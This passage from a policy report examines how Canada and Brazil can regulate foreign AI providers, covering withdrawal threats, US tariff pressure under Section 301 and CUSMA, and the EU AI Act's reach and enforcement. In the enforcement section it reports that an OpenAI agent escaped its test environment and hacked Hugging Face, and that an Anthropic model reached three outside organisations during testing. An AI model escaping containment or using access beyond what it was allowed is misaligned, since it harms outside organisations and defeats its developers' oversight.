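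Bill C-34 would make one part of this compulsory by requiring chatbot operators to give the new regulator any criteria they use for alerting the police. In *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, arcanistzed argues that the shooting appears to have strongly influenced the bill. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) found it unclear whether he meant C-34 or a new law.

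### What strengthens or weakens a country's position

Brazil's biggest advantage in dealing with foreign providers is its number of users. In August 2025 OpenAI ranked Brazil among its top three countries by weekly ChatGPT users and put Brazilian traffic at about 140 million messages a day. A national household survey that year found that about 50 million Brazilians had used generative AI, more than the population of Canada. A provider that left Brazil would give up one of the world's largest audiences to its rivals.

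More users do not always mean more profit, though. Canada has about a fifth of Brazil's population but an economy of roughly the same size in dollar terms, so the average Canadian can spend far more on a subscription. The two markets may be worth similar amounts to a company that sells mainly to businesses. Brazil's advantage is greater with companies that earn money from advertising or want data and market share.

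A company with a local office has more to lose by leaving, because it would have to dismiss staff and let down the customers those staff have signed up. OpenAI has an office in São Paulo, which probably makes it more willing to negotiate with Brazil than a company whose app is only available there. The effect is modest, since X closed its Brazilian operations within days when it wanted to.

Government contracts can influence foreign providers if they are large enough. Canada's advertising boycott of Meta failed because the government was a minor customer. A ministry that buys AI for hundreds of thousands of civil servants would be a much more important customer and could require test results and incident reports in the contract without waiting for a statute. Provincial governments, hospitals and public banks could ask for the same terms.

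Competing suppliers make a provider's withdrawal more harmful to the provider and less harmful to the country. Canada has Cohere, a Toronto company that develops its own language models and sells them mostly to businesses and governments. The federal government committed up to C$240 million to a computing project for Cohere in 2024 and agreed in 2025 to explore using its technology in the public service. In an interview introduced by Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, Solomon described "sovereign control" as one of the three aims of the national AI strategy. Cohere is a realistic alternative for a bank that wants to search its documents, but less obviously for a teenager who uses ChatGPT.

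Open-weight models improve a country's position in a different way, because a hospital running one on its own servers could keep using it even if every American company left. But the hospital would gradually fall behind unless someone kept releasing better models.

Many businesses in Brazil and Canada would suffer if an AI provider they depend on withdrew. Brazil's statistics agency found that 41.9% of industrial companies with at least 100 employees used AI in 2024, up from 16.9% in 2022. Statistics Canada found that about 12% of Canadian businesses were using it to produce goods or services in spring 2025. The surveys cover different kinds of companies, so they don't show that Brazil is more dependent.

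If the Recife clinic had a month's notice that it would lose its Californian model, it might reasonably write to its deputy asking for the government to back down. A provider with ten thousand such customers could have each of them lobbying on its behalf, unpaid. The clinic's dependence also gives the provider something to lose, because the clinic's fees are part of its local profit, but the clinic would probably suffer first.

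Companies can reduce this risk by testing a second model before they need it. But a small company that can't retrain a model would still have to accept whatever safety training its next supplier had done.

### Would strict rules keep new models out of a small country?

The argument that foreign providers would withdraw is strongest for small ones. A start-up with a companion app and 50,000 Canadian users has to pay for the same legal advice as a company with five million. If its Canadian profit is C$200,000 a year and compliance costs C$300,000, it will block Canadian visitors unless leaving would hurt it elsewhere. Canadians will never see the app and nobody will announce its withdrawal, so counts of famous products that arrived late will understate the problem.

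Delay also does more harm as models improve faster. When Canadians waited for Bard in 2023, they could use ChatGPT, which was at least as good. A company that waits nine months for a much better coding or research model in 2026 may lose customers to a foreign competitor that already has it. If several providers hold back their best models for the same legal reason, switching to a rival provider helps less. Companies have withheld AI products even from the EU, a far larger market than Canada or Brazil.

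The Canadian cases are poor evidence against an AI statute, because Canada has never had one in force. Bard and Claude arrived late, when ordinary privacy law applied and an AI bill was pending, but they launched without any change to the law or the bill. The clearest example of a rule reducing people's access to AI is Brazil's order against Meta, which deprived them of some minor tools and delayed the launch of Meta AI. So far, reaching these audiences has been worth the work of compliance for large providers.

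A country with weak rules can also get a worse version of a product than other countries do. In August 2026 Meta agreed to new safety features for American teenagers as part of a settlement worth $18 billion. Daflos (2026), in *B.C. slams self-regulation as $18B Meta settlement won’t change social media*, reports that Meta would not introduce them in Canada. Meta had already paid to design the features, so extending them should have been fairly cheap. Its refusal suggests that a company may keep even an existing safeguard out of a country that doesn't require it.

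A rule's strictness is also a poor measure of its cost. A requirement to send a regulator existing test results, with large penalties for lying, could be strict and still cost almost nothing to follow. A vague requirement can be expensive because the company has to guess what will satisfy the regulator. arcanistzed criticises C-34 for being vague in this way. The bill requires chatbot operators to take "adequate" measures against harmful content and behaviour but doesn't list what the regulator must consider when judging them, although it does for social media companies. Adding factors such as the operator's size, its control over the model and what is technically feasible would make it cheaper to launch a chatbot in Canada without removing any duties that protect the teenager in Winnipeg.

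## Trade pressure from the United States

A provider that wants to keep its Canadian or Brazilian users without accepting the local rules can also ask the US government for help. The government can put tariffs on a country's exports until the country changes a law. Exporters unrelated to AI, such as a smelter in Quebec or an aircraft factory in São Paulo state, could lose orders as a result.

### From a fine to a tariff

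Companies usually take their complaints to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements and investigates foreign trade barriers. Its most flexible tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025) explains that a foreign practice can be "unreasonable" under this law without breaking any trade agreement, if it is otherwise unfair and inequitable. USTR can impose tariffs if it finds that the practice also burdens American commerce.

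Foreign rules for technology companies have been a priority for the United States since February 2025, when President Trump signed a memorandum against "overseas extortion" and unfair fines. In August 2025 he threatened to limit chip exports to countries that regulate or tax American technology companies. Any large AI data centre in Canada or Brazil would need such chips. Members of Congress cited the February memorandum in a July 2026 letter about Brazil (Office of Adrian Smith, 2026).

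A tariff can easily cost more than the fine that provoked it. Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338, caps fines at R$50 million per violation, or about US$9 million. A 25% tariff on US$1 billion of annual Brazilian exports would come to US$250 million a year, more than 25 times as much. American importers pay the tariff at customs, but Brazilian exporters bear part of the cost through lower prices and lost orders. Those exporters then have a reason to lobby their government to settle the case that led to the tariff, even though they had no part in it.

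How much this matters depends partly on how much a country sells to the United States. These are approximate figures for goods in 2024.

| | Share of exports going to the United States | Those exports as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 76% | 19% |
| Brazil | 12% | 2% |
| European Union | 21% of exports outside the EU | 3% |

Canada is in by far the weakest position. Brazil is a little less exposed than the EU on these figures, and it sells more than twice as much to China as to the United States. But Brazil has less to retaliate with, because American companies sold about US$50 billion of goods there in 2024, compared with about US$370 billion in the EU. The EU also has a 2023 law against economic coercion, which lets it restrict foreign companies' services, intellectual property and access to public contracts. The United States has still put pressure on the EU over its AI Act,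 despite these advantages.

### Canada's concessions on taxes and streaming

Canada's digital services tax charged large companies 3% of certain revenue from Canadian users, such as online advertising sales. The first payments, which covered revenue going back to 2022, were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later, the Canadian government announced that it would drop the tax so that talks could resume.

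Canada clearly repealed the tax in response to US pressure, but it gained little by doing so. Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35% on 1 August, and in October he broke off talks again over a television advertisement by the Ontario government. The American lobby group Americans for Tax Reform has since cited the repeal as a model for dealing with Brazil.

The government made a second concession in June 2026, on streaming services. On 21 May the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, had told large foreign streamers to spend 15% of their Canadian revenue on Canadian content. On 3 June the government directed the CRTC to review and reverse that decision, and promised about $600 million a year of public money instead, according to *They Already Had Almost Everything* by the law professor Appleton (2026). The Justice Department confirmed in a July letter that the government also meant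 to replace an earlier 5% contribution with public funding. Foreign streamers never paid the 5%, because the courts suspended it during their appeal.

American officials had complained about these streaming payments for years, so trade was probably one motive. The evidence is less direct than for the digital services tax, because Trump hadn't broken off talks over the payments just beforehand.

The North American trade agreement, known in Canada as CUSMA, came up for review, and on 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend it, citing "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*, 2026). U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer raised a concern largely unrelated to technology, that China could use Canada as a back door into the American market (Global News, *U.S. flags concerns over Canada’s ties to China*, 2026).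 Unless the three countries agree to extend the agreement, it will be reviewed every year and expire in 2036. Any of them can leave with six months' notice.

Canada and the United States came close to a separate deal on tariffs that August. Greer announced on 18 August that the deal would include "digital trade alignment", but nobody explained what the phrase meant. The talks collapsed on the evening of 21 August, and new American duties took effect just after midnight. Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, later said that at the final session the Americans were still asking Canada to remove its rules on making Canadian programmes prominent on streaming services. Canada was willing to discuss payments by the streaming services but refused to give up measures protecting the French language.

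The two governments disagree about what happened. *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that the Canadian trade minister, Dominic LeBlanc, said the United States had withdrawn its position on prominence, while Greer said the problem was the payments. Appleton adds that steel, cars and lumber were a larger part of the talks and that no single issue killed the deal. The CRTC went ahead with the prominence rules anyway, according to The Canadian Press' *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules* (2026).

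### What CUSMA lets an AI regulator demand

CUSMA already limits what Canada can require of American AI companies. Only governments can bring a case under these limits, so a company that objects to a Canadian law has to persuade the US government to bring one. Three of its articles matter most for AI.

Article 19.16 bars Canada from demanding access to a company's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of selling or using the software in Canada. The digital safety plan that Bill C-34 would require of chatbot operators shouldn't breach the article, because an operator can write one without handing over any code. A duty to disclose test results or a summary of training data shouldn't breach it either, for the same reason.

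If the regulator needed the code, it could rely on an exception for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or enforcement action, provided it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. The exception should cover an inquiry into why a chatbot failed to respond to a suicidal teenager in Winnipeg. It is less clear whether it covers a routine examination of every new model before release. A government could avoid most of the problem by having its examiners test the model through an API without seeing the code.

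Model weights are harder to classify because CUSMA doesn't define source code. Weights are numbers that a computer adjusts during training, not instructions that a programmer writes, so on a natural reading the article doesn't protect them. An American provider would probably argue that its weights express an algorithm and are worth more than any of its code.

Article 19.12 of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement bars Canada from requiring companies to use or locate computing facilities in Canada as a condition of doing business there. Requiring a company to disclose information about a model or appoint a representative would not breach this rule, because the company could keep its servers outside Canada. The article has no public-policy exception of its own.

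A separate rule, Article 19.11, protects transfers of data across borders, but it allows restrictions that are necessary for a legitimate public purpose and don't discriminate arbitrarily. The privacy bill, C-36, would make a Winnipeg clinic assess the risks before sending patients' data to California. Canada should be able to defend this requirement because it doesn't forbid the transfer. The digital chapter also exempts government procurement, so Ottawa can insist on Canadian servers when it buys AI for its own departments.

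Article 15.6 bars Canada from requiring an American service supplier to have a representative office or a company in Canada, or to be resident there, in order to serve Canadians from abroad. Brazil requires internet companies to have a seat and a legal entity in the country, and Canada would very probably breach the article if it copied that rule. A duty to name a Canadian law firm that can accept legal papers is much easier to defend, because the provider would not need an office or company in Canada. That duty is the safer option if the committee studying C-34 wants to make it easier to serve legal papers on foreign chatbot companies, though it would not help collect a fine.

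Duties to disclose model information don't raise an issue under Article 15.6, since a company can send documents from anywhere.

Canada could also invoke CUSMA's general exceptions, which cover measures necessary to protect health or public order, or to enforce otherwise valid laws on matters such as privacy and safety. Necessity would be difficult to show because a panel would ask whether something less restrictive would have worked, and the law firm is an obvious alternative to a local-office rule. The exception for cultural industries covers fields such as film, music and publishing, so it wouldn't protect rules for a general chatbot. That exception also allows the United States to retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect.

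In an ordinary CUSMA dispute, a panel decides whether a country broke the rules before the other side can retaliate. Washington imposed the August duties without a panel ruling. It used Section 338 of a 1930 tariff law, which lets the president act against countries that discriminate against American commerce. A carefully drafted AI law would give Canada a strong legal defence but might not stop the tariffs.

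### The American case against Brazil

Brazil has no free trade agreement with the United States, so it is not bound by any equivalent of CUSMA's digital trade chapter. The United States has instead pressured Brazil with tariffs, a trade investigation and sanctions on individuals.

In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, complaining about the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro and about court orders to American social networks. The tariff took effect in August with hundreds of exemptions, including for aircraft and orange juice. In November, as Americans worried about grocery prices, Trump also exempted coffee, beef and other foods. Brazil had announced no digital concession in return. Xinhua's *U.S. unveils 25 pct tariffs on certain goods from Brazil* (2026) reports that the US Supreme Court struck the tariffs down in February 2026 because emergency powers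 did not authorize them.

The sanctions targeted Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Federal Court justice who suspended X and Rumble. On 30 July 2025 the US Treasury used a law meant for serious human rights abuses and corruption to freeze any assets he had under American jurisdiction and bar Americans from doing business with him. It added his wife in September. The sanctions didn't stop Bolsonaro's trial, and that month a panel including Moraes convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on both Moraes and his wife in December, shortly after Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a bill to shorten sentences like Bolsonaro's, but without any announced change in how Brazil treats technology companies. The sanctions may still worry judges and regulators who have to decide cases against American AI companies, especially officials with savings or family in the United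 States.

The Section 301 investigation lasted longer. USTR opened it on 15 July 2025 with a long list of subjects, from ethanol to illegal deforestation. Its digital complaints concerned:

- the Supreme Federal Court's June 2025 ruling making platforms liable for some of their users' posts;
- secret court orders to remove posts and accounts, and the fines, suspensions and threats of arrest that followed when companies refused;
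- limits on sending personal data abroad;
- Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, which competes with American payment companies.

USTR did not uphold all of these. In its findings of 1 June 2026, USTR (2026) objected to the secret orders, the fines, the restrictions on companies' assets and the favouring of Pix. It made no finding for now on the liability ruling or on data transfers, as Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) points out. Both are closer to AI regulation than the orders about political posts are, because they concern general rules for online services and data handling.

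As a result, the United States imposed a 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods from 22 July 2026, with exemptions for coffee, beef and some orange products. This added to an existing 10% tariff, according to the law firm Wiley's *USTR Announces Final Section 301 Tariff Action on Brazil* (2026). A separate 12.5% tariff followed two days later, based on an investigation into forced labour that covered 60 economies. Brazil said it would use its Reciprocity Law, which allows retaliation, and take the matter to the World Trade Organization (Xinhua, *Brazil rejects new U.S. tariffs, to take action at WTO*, 2026).

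Talks have since stalled. *BRAZIL* (Harrison, 2026) reported that on 25 November Greer proposed additional tariffs on Brazilian exports such as sugar and aircraft. Brazil answered that it would not give in to this kind of threat, according to *EEUU esboza nuevos aranceles contra Brasil* (Europa Press, 2026).

### How far Brazil changed course

Brazil's one documented concession came before the large tariffs. In March 2025 the government shelved a plan to tax big technology companies, partly because the tax might have looked like a response to Trump's tariff threats, according to two officials cited in Reuters' *Brazil holds off big tech tax amid Trump tariff talks, say sources* (2025). The government decided to focus instead on a bill about competition between digital platforms.

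After that, Brazil mostly kept regulating internet companies. On 17 September 2025, with the 50% tariff in force, the government sent Congress the competition bill, PL 4675/2025, and President Lula signed the ECA Digital, the law protecting children online. The May 2026 decree requiring internet companies to have a legal representative came during the Section 301 case, and the Supreme Federal Court made its liability ruling final about two weeks after USTR announced its findings.

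The digital markets bill is the best test, because American opponents have campaigned directly against it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in *U.S. Chamber Warns Brazil’s Proposed Digital Platform Legislation Would Harm Consumers* (2026) that the bill would single out a few mainly American companies, and members of Congress asked Greer in their July letter to take up the matter. The Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote several times, most recently in November, but passed the bill on 3 December, eight days after the new tariff threat. The bill now goes to the Senate.

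The bill would create a new unit in Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to examine the largest digital companies. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, a group would have to earn at least R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil to qualify. Cade would then consider whether the group controls a digital ecosystem that other businesses depend on. Google, Microsoft and Meta could qualify. A company that mainly sells a chatbot might earn enough, but Cade would find it harder to show that it controls such an ecosystem.

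A company that Cade designates would not automatically take on new duties. Cade's interim president, Diogo Thomson de Andrade, describes a "regulatory dialogue" in which the authority sets obligations case by case (Câmara dos Deputados' *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*). This makes the bill milder than the EU's equivalent. The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's Big Tech bill* called the July version "the European machine, minus the bite". American pressure may have encouraged that design, but so may Brazilian companies or Cade's preference for flexible rules.

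### Discrimination or equal treatment

The United States complains mostly that Canada's digital rules discriminate against American companies. Steve Verheul, Canada's former chief trade negotiator, told a conference in October that Washington sees policies aimed at big technology companies this way, and that non-discriminatory ones are hard to design because so many of the largest companies are American. Ottawa usually answers that its laws apply to companies of any nationality, which is true of C-34's definition of an operator.

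C-34 could affect American companies more than others, even though its wording treats them equally. It covers only chatbots that the public can use, which excludes most of what Canada's Cohere sells. If the cabinet set a high user threshold, nearly all the regulated companies might be American. Canada could respond to a US complaint by arguing that teenagers use those chatbots and don't use Cohere's products, so the different treatment reflects a difference in risk. That argument would be more convincing if the threshold were low enough to cover a popular Chinese or Canadian companion app.

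The main American charge against Brazil is censorship. USTR (2026) quotes Greer accusing Brazil of punishing American companies "for refusing to censor political speech". In USTR's most serious example, Brazilian courts ordered platforms to suspend accounts belonging to people in the United States, sometimes worldwide, and forbade the platforms to tell the account holders.

The Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil reported in *Itamaraty critica investigação e tarifaço dos EUA* (2026) that Brazil's foreign ministry called the investigation an attempt to interfere in the Brazilian justice system. The American consumer group Public Citizen argued in *Comments to the U.S. Trade Representative on USTR 2025 0043* (2025) that there was no legal basis for trade sanctions against Brazil.

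Brazil has a good sovereignty argument for a rule that takes effect in Brazil, but a weaker one for an order that removes a post in Florida. Most AI duties are of the first kind. If Brazil required chatbots to give suicidal teenagers there a crisis line, providers could comply without changing anything for Americans. A worldwide order restricting what a chatbot may say about a Brazilian politician, however, would restart the censorship dispute.

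### What pressure has done to AI legislation so far

American trade pressure has most clearly affected taxes and streaming payments. There is no comparable evidence that it has changed an AI bill in Canada or Brazil.

Canada's AIDA died two weeks before Trump returned to office. The government could have revived it later, but industry had been criticising it long before the tariffs. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that constraining AI was hard when the United States and China had no desire to accept limits. His remark shows that American policy influenced Canadian thinking, but not that Canada gave up the bill to avoid a tariff.

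American companies are still asking for changes to other Canadian laws. *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* (Collins, 2026) reports that an industry group for Amazon, Google, Meta and Apple sent negotiators its objections in the autumn, including to the Online News Act and Canadian copyright protections. Verheul expects the main disputes to be over streaming, news, cloud computing and control of data. C-36 could become part of the dispute over control of data.

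The announcement of USTR's findings on Brazil doesn't mention the AI bill, though American critics do attack the bill. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Brazil’s digital power grab punishes America and helps China* claims that it has already frozen large AI investments and urges the administration to keep up the pressure. But the Chamber's president gave only domestic reasons for the bill's delay. Fear of tariffs may also have made some deputies more cautious, but it seems unlikely to be the main reason the AI bill is stuck, since the Chamber passed the digital markets bill during a tariff dispute.

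The pressure could increase once either country tries to enforce an AI law. An American provider facing a billion-dollar penalty under C-34 would almost certainly ask the US government for help. Canada could also accept limits before then in exchange for lower tariffs on steel or cars. Appleton warns that a clause in a trade agreement is much harder to remove than a tariff, which a president can lift with a signature. If "digital trade alignment" came to mean a promise not to regulate AI more strictly than the United States does, it could bind Canadian governments long after the tariffs were lifted.

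## How the EU AI Act changes what developers do worldwide

A provider that serves Canada and Brazil almost always serves the EU too, so it already has to follow the EU's AI Act. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. If the Act makes a provider test a model more carefully, Canadian and Brazilian users may also benefit, because they usually get the same model. Canada and Brazil can therefore rely on the EU for some of the regulation. How much they can rely on it depends on which EU duties change a model everywhere and which change only what users in the EU see.

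### How the Act reaches a company in California

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and for the general-purpose models inside them. *Article 2* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies both sets of rules to any provider that places its product on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must write technical documentation, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

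The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". Its provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, even if training hasn't finished. Brazil's PL 2338 also uses the term "systemic risk" but sets no numerical threshold for it.

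The Act also covers providers and deployers abroad when someone in the EU uses their system's output, a rule that PL 2338 lacks. If a laboratory in Recife ran an AI system on scans from a hospital in Lisbon and emailed back a diagnosis, the Act would cover the laboratory. The rule applies only to AI systems, so it would not by itself impose the duties for general-purpose models on a Californian company that developed the laboratory's model. The rule has had little effect so far because the requirements for high-risk medical software don't start until 2028.

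A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a general-purpose model on the market there. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has prepared the required documents, keeps a copy of them for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court requires internet companies to have a local entity that pays their fines, but Article 54 doesn't make the representative pay the provider's fines.

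The copyright policy raises the question of whether a duty covers training done abroad, which PL 2338 leaves open. Recital 106, in the Act's preamble, would apply the policy wherever the training took place, to stop companies from gaining an advantage by training in countries with looser copyright rules. But a recital only helps courts interpret a law and can't create a duty by itself. A company that trained in Texas could argue that EU copyright law never covered the copying there, so a policy of complying with that law requires nothing for those copies.

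### What counts as placing a model on the market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't binding, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act. The examples in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) cover all four supply routes, whether or not the provider charges.

A provider places a model on the market when it puts the model into its own chatbot on the web or in an app store, regardless of the number of users. The duties apply even if the provider offers only the chatbot and not the model itself. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* cites recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once the provider sells a system containing it.

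The EU AI Act also covers developers that sell API access, so a Californian company that sells access to one firm in Munich has the same basic duties as one with a famous chatbot. Under Canada's C-34, the company selling API access would probably have no such duties.

The guidelines also cover models inside other firms' products. If the Californian company supplies the Munich bookkeeping firm, it has placed its model on the EU market and remains responsible for it. If it supplies a Winnipeg firm that sells its program in Germany, the Californian company is still the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU. If it has, the Winnipeg firm becomes the provider and takes on documentation duties for a model it didn't train. A large provider could therefore use its contract terms to pass these duties to a small Canadian customer.

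A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute. A start-up in Recife would hardly ever use that much.

Open weights count as on the market once the provider uploads them to a public site. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the site that hosts the files doesn't become the provider. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and the need for a representative, unless they carry systemic risk. The licence must also be properly open, and the guidelines rule out limits like the one in Meta's Llama licences, which require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Even exempt providers need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

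### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the rules on models for their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information under Article 91, evaluate a model under Article 92, order changes under Article 93 and impose fines under Article 101, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). An Article 93 order can restrict a model's supply, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. The maximum fine is the greater of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, figures given in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

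According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers and to use its formal powers when dialogue isn't enough.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm, the EU representative for some of these providers, found the Office very cooperative before August. The requests suggest that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

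The Act's first serious test concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. This summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

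Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It has announced no fine, restriction or recall under these powers.

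Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The guidelines partly support this view, because they treat a model's life as starting with its first large training run, and the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout that life.

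The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which poorly describes an agent escaping and breaking into another organisation, even though the agent is acting in the real world. Whether the exemption applies may also differ between a model already on sale and one not yet released. If the lawyers are right, the EU has little control over a frontier model while only its developer is using it. PL 2338 contains almost the same exemption, with the same exception, so the same argument would arise in Brazil.

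### What the EU postponed

In July 2026 the EU delayed another part of the Act through amendments known as the digital omnibus. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will start on 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Member states share enforcement with the Commission, and by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had named the contact point due in August 2025.

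The omnibus didn't postpone the duties for general-purpose models, though models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It also added a ban, in force since 2 December, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and systems whose providers haven't taken reasonable steps to prevent such output.

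### Why EU rules sometimes spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in 2012 and wrote a book about it in 2020. In her account, EU rules spread mainly because companies find it cheaper to follow one strict standard everywhere than to run several. This is the *de facto* effect. Other governments may also copy EU law, which is the *de jure* effect. She gives five conditions for the first kind:

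- The market is large enough that companies won't give it up. The EU has about 450 million fairly wealthy people.
- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The Commission can impose large fines, but its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).
- The rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
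- Companies can't escape by moving. A bank may be able to book a trade in another country, but a chatbot provider that wants European users has to accept the law where they live.
- Making separate versions for the EU and the rest of the world is impossible or too expensive.

AI only partly meets the last condition. Training a frontier model costs too much to do twice for one market, so if a company leaves a book out of its training data because of European law, Canadian users also get a model trained without it. But a company can usually tell where a user is, so it can turn a warning label, an opt-out form or an image filter on or off by country.

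In 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They tentatively forecast that both kinds of effect were likely for parts of the Act. They thought the *de facto* effect was especially likely for large American technology companies with systems that the Act classified as high-risk. They also expected rules to spread more when compliance changed an early stage of development, because a company that complied only in the EU would have to maintain two separate products from that stage on.

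The forecast about high-risk systems can't be tested yet, because the EU has postponed those rules. The evidence so far comes from the duties for general-purpose models, which weren't in the Commission's original 2021 proposal.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance with these duties. Independent experts, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Microsoft also signed, as did the Canadian company Cohere, which thereby made commitments to the EU that no Canadian AI statute requires.

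Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) calls Meta the notable exception among leading Western developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show in its own way that it meets all its duties under the Act, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Both can expect more questions from the AI Office, while signatories may get lower fines. The signatures show that most large providers want an agreed way to comply in Europe, but they are weaker evidence that anyone has changed a product for the rest of the world.

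### What the EU caused, and what it didn't

Voluntary commitments explain companies' first safety frameworks better than EU law does, though companies may have made those commitments partly because they expected regulation. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The Code requires signatories to have one, but Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the EU formally adopted the Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Cohere, promised to publish frameworks. Meta did so in February 2025, five months before it rejected the Code.

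California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Both laws cover Meta whether or not it signs the EU's code of practice. Their fines are small by EU standards, but American courts can enforce them without help from abroad.

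People in Canada or Brazil who want to read about a model's safety probably benefit more from California's rules than from the EU's. Under the Code, a company sends its full framework and its report on each model to the AI Office, but it has to publish summaries only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The full reports may improve how the company tests its models, but the Canadian and Brazilian governments have no right to see them.

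The EU has contributed more to transparency about training data. In July 2025 the Commission issued a template for the public summary, asking large companies to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. Another Californian law has required developers to post information about their training data since January 2026, but only at a high level. A list of domains in a company's summary would therefore be evidence of the EU's influence. The Recife newspaper could check that list for its own site, and finding it there might help the newspaper claim payment under PL 2338 if the bill passes.

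Some EU protections don't apply to users outside the EU. Meta offered Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their posts in AI training, but didn't offer Americans one. It gave Brazilians a simpler form after Brazil's own data protection authority intervened.

The response to Grok's sexual images was more mixed. The Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Several other governments were also demanding action. That month X announced a worldwide limit on editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. But it blocked Grok from generating such images of real people only in places where they were illegal, so countries without a law against them got only the editing limit.

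### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have sometimes responded to EU law by keeping products out. These are some of the best-known cases.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
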